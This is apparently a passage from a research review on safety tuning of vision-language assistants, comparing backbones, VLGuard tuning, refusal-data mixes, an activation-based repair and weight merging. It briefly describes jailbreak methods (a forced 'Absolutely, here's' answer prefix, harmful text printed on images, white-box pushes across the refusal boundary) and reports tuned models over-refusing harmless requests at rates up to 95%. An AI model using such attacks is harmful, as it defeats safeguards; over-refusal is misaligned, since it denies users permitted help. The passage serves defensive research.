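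Preference training on SPA-VL reversed which backbone was safer. The Tulu 2 model's rate of unsafe answers to text requests was 6 percentage points higher than the Vicuna model's without this training and 14 points lower with it. Tulu 2 still comes out ahead if its average unsafe rate should be about 23%, as the paper's separate test results suggest. It also refused fewer harmless requests. The backbone still made a difference, but the models' safety beforehand did not predict which would be safer after the training.

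### How much of the backbone late tuning hides

The extreme over-refusal that Lee and colleagues reported is probably avoidable. They describe their late training stage as fine-tuning on VLGuard and don't mention adding ordinary examples. When Zong's team tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B on VLGuard alone, the model refused 58% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's own training data cut this to 19%, and adding 5,000 text-only examples from another collection worked about as well.

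Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, repeated this comparison on assistants with four different backbones. The table shows refusals of XSTest's text prompts. "Mixed" means VLGuard with 5,000 ordinary examples, and "alone" means VLGuard only. Both kinds of tuning came after multimodal training.

| Backbone | Harmful refused: before | mixed | alone | Harmless refused: before | mixed | alone |
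|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 75.5% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 8.0% | 22.8% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 84.5% | 97.0% | 99.5% | 10.0% | 22.4% | 38.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.5% | 89.5% | 99.5% | 5.2% | 12.4% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.5% | 92.0% | 99.0% | 9.6% | 17.2% | 39.6% |

Before the tuning, the best and worst of these assistants were 26 points apart on harmful prompts. Tuning on VLGuard mixed with ordinary examples reduced the gap to 7.5 points and raised over-refusal by 7 to 15 points. Tuning on VLGuard alone removed the gap almost completely, but the assistants then refused 38–57% of harmless prompts. Late safety tuning that includes ordinary examples can therefore outweigh the backbone's effect on plainly worded text requests, with a moderate increase in over-refusal.

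The effect was even stronger with images. Before the tuning, each of the four assistants did not refuse at least 96% of the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench. After it, that share fell below 0.4% for all four, whether or not the tuning included the ordinary examples.

When told to begin their answers with "Absolutely, here's", LLaVA-1.5 7B failed to refuse 78% of AdvBench's harmful instructions, and MiniGPT-v2, which is built on Llama-2-chat, failed to refuse 23%. Fine-tuning the already trained models on VLGuard together with ordinary examples lowered these rates to 13% and 5%. This narrowed the gap between the two models but did not close it. The backbone may not explain the whole gap, because the models also differ in other ways.

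Safety tuning can also make newer models refuse more harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Rong and colleagues in which VLGuard tuning raised the share of harmless requests that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused from 21% to 95%. The grounding study's own tuning of Qwen3-VL-8B had a smaller effect on refusals of harmless requests, but it still taught the model to refuse when asked to mark something in a picture. Refusals of these marking requests rose from 10% to 97% on VLSU, which is related to the training data, and from 5% to 69% on Asimov-2.0, which is not.

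Safety tuning on text alone, by contrast, improved refusals on text in two models but did little for requests with images. Such tuning resembles what a developer might hope to gain from a better-aligned backbone. After Zong's team tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B on text-only refusals, it refused every plain AdvBench instruction but still failed to refuse 87% of the harmful requests in FigStep, which are drawn as images, compared with 90% before. When Lee and colleagues applied DPO with text-only safety data to the Tulu 2 model, its rate of unsafe answers fell from 64.7% to 40.9% on text but only from 95.4% to 90.8% on images.

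### Refusals attached to ordinary pictures

Wang's team suspected that the content of safety examples matters less than how many refusals the training data contain. Nearly every example in ordinary multimodal data follows the user's instruction, which teaches the model to answer any request that comes with a picture. To test this, they took 2,000 harmless conversations about medical images and replaced one answer in each with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". They added 5,000 ordinary examples and used LoRA to fine-tune four already trained assistants on the mixture.

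| Assistant and backbone | Harmful image requests not refused | Harmful text refused | Harmless text refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna 7B | 96.4% → 5.6% | 75.5% → 82.0% | 8.0% → 9.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna 13B | 97.8% → 1.8% | 84.5% → 90.5% | 10.0% → 9.6% |
| Yi-VL, Yi 6B | 93.5% → 3.6% | 41.5% → 67.0% | 4.8% → 10.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Mistral 7B | 99.9% → 2.6% | 58.5% → 65.5% | 5.2% → 8.8% |

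The tuning nearly removed the differences between backbones on images but kept most of them on text. The Vicuna 7B model's refusal rate on harmful text prompts was 17 points higher than the Mistral model's before the tuning and 16.5 points higher after it. This makes sense if the new examples taught the models when to use an existing ability and contained no information about what is harmful. VLGuard, which does contain such information, raised the Mistral model's text refusals to 89.5%.

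Wang and colleagues conclude that the assistants had never lost the ability to recognize harmful requests with images. Refusals made up 29% of the new examples, so a model that had learned to refuse at random would have refused about 29% of all requests. The tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B instead refused 94% of the harmful image requests and 0.1% of requests from its original training collection. The argument is reasonable, but the model might have learned to refuse odd-looking inputs, since these attacks print harmful words on or under the picture. After tuning, it also refused 12% of ordinary requests from a different collection, MMInstruct, possibly because it had learned from the medical examples to decline when asked to describe an image.

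When *MMAligner* later applied the same recipe to its own data, the results were less favourable. All four assistants refused 100% of harmful image requests in MM-SafetyBench, but they also refused many ordinary questions. Such side effects seem to depend heavily on which training examples contain the refusals.

The timing of refusal training also matters. Wang's team also mixed such refusals into LLaVA-1.5's full second-stage training, where the ordinary data contain few refusals outside the ShareGPT conversations. When the added refusals made up 2% of the data, or about 13,000 examples, the share of MM-SafetyBench requests that the model didn't refuse fell only to 59%, and FigStep attacks still succeeded 99% of the time. Raising the proportion to 5% didn't help. The researchers attribute the weak result to the low proportion of refusals.

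Zong's results suggest that the proportion of refusals in the training data isn't the whole explanation. When his team mixed VLGuard into the second-stage data, it made up just 0.3% of the total, and FigStep's success rate fell to zero. When refusals are a tiny part of the training data, it apparently matters that they are responses to harmful requests.

### Moving harmful requests back across the boundary

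*MMAligner* is also the name of a repair based on the paper's account of why images weaken refusals. For each harmful request with an image, the repair calculates

δ = s − τ

where s is the request's position along the refusal direction and τ is the refusal boundary for inputs with images. A negative δ means that the request lies outside the boundary and the model will probably answer. Training then adjusts the model, using LoRA, to reduce

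0.5 × log(1 + e^(−δ)) + 0.05 × max(0, δ)²

The first term is large for requests outside the boundary and pulls them inside it. The second keeps them from moving much too far, which could damage the model's ability to write readable replies. Training alternates between this step and one that keeps the internal states of harmless requests close to their original values. The table compares the repair with ordinary supervised tuning on the same 200 pairs of requests from MM-SafetyBench.

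| Backbone | Refused, no repair | Refused, ordinary tuning | Refused, repair | Jailbreaks refused, no repair | Jailbreaks refused, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 25.4% | 36.7% | 100% | 26.3% | 96.8% |
| Mistral | 29.2% | 84.2% | 99.2% | 33.6% | 97.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 36.5% | 82.0% | 100% | 47.7% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 61.3% | 66.2% | 100% | 64.3% | 100% |

Ordinary tuning left the models' refusal rates as much as 48 points apart, and the repair brought them within a point of each other. After the repair, the average refusal rate on MM-SafetyBench was above 99%, and average scores on two tests of visual ability fell by less than 2%. When the first part of the formula was removed, refusal rates stayed near their old level in every model but Llama. Removing the second part kept refusal rates near 100%, but all four models did worse on MMBench.

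The repair worked as well on Mistral, which refuses little on its own, as on Llama. The method needs some text refusals to locate the refusal direction, but evidently not many. For the kinds of image requests tested here, a developer who plans to use the method has little reason to choose a backbone for its refusals.

The loss of usefulness may be greater than 2%. The two tests of visual ability, MMBench and MMStar, consist of ordinary multiple-choice questions. They would not detect an increase in refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the kind of over-refusal that late VLGuard tuning caused.

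The repair also held up when the team attacked it with full access to the models' weights. Slightly altered images produced harmful answers in at most 5% of cases. The harshest test, which pushed the internal states directly back across the boundary, again showed a difference between the assistants: it succeeded in 30% of cases with Qwen and in none with Llama.

### Borrowing refusals from a related model

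Models that share an architecture can exchange safety training. Lee and colleagues averaged the weights of two versions of their Llama-2-chat assistant, one tuned on VLGuard afterwards and one trained further on conversations about images:

merged weights = 0.4 × safety-tuned weights + 0.6 × conversational weights

The merged Llama-2-chat model gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of text requests and 0.7% of image requests, and its visual score recovered from 42.3% to 61.6%. The merged Vicuna model gave unsafe answers about as rarely, and its over-refusal rate fell from 92.8% to 31.1%, but its visual score reached only 49.4%. The team also merged the safety-tuned Llama-2-chat model with the untuned Tulu 2 assistant, which is possible because both descend from Llama 2. The resulting model gave unsafe answers to fewer than 2% of both text and image requests.

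*InferAligner* (2024) introduced an early method for using a related model's alignment without changing any weights. It takes vectors from Llama-2-chat that represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and uses them to steer LLaVA's internal states towards refusal while it answers. A developer can then build on one backbone and use vectors from another to induce refusals. The two backbones probably need to be closely related, since the image shifts that Yin and colleagues measured did not transfer between separately trained models.
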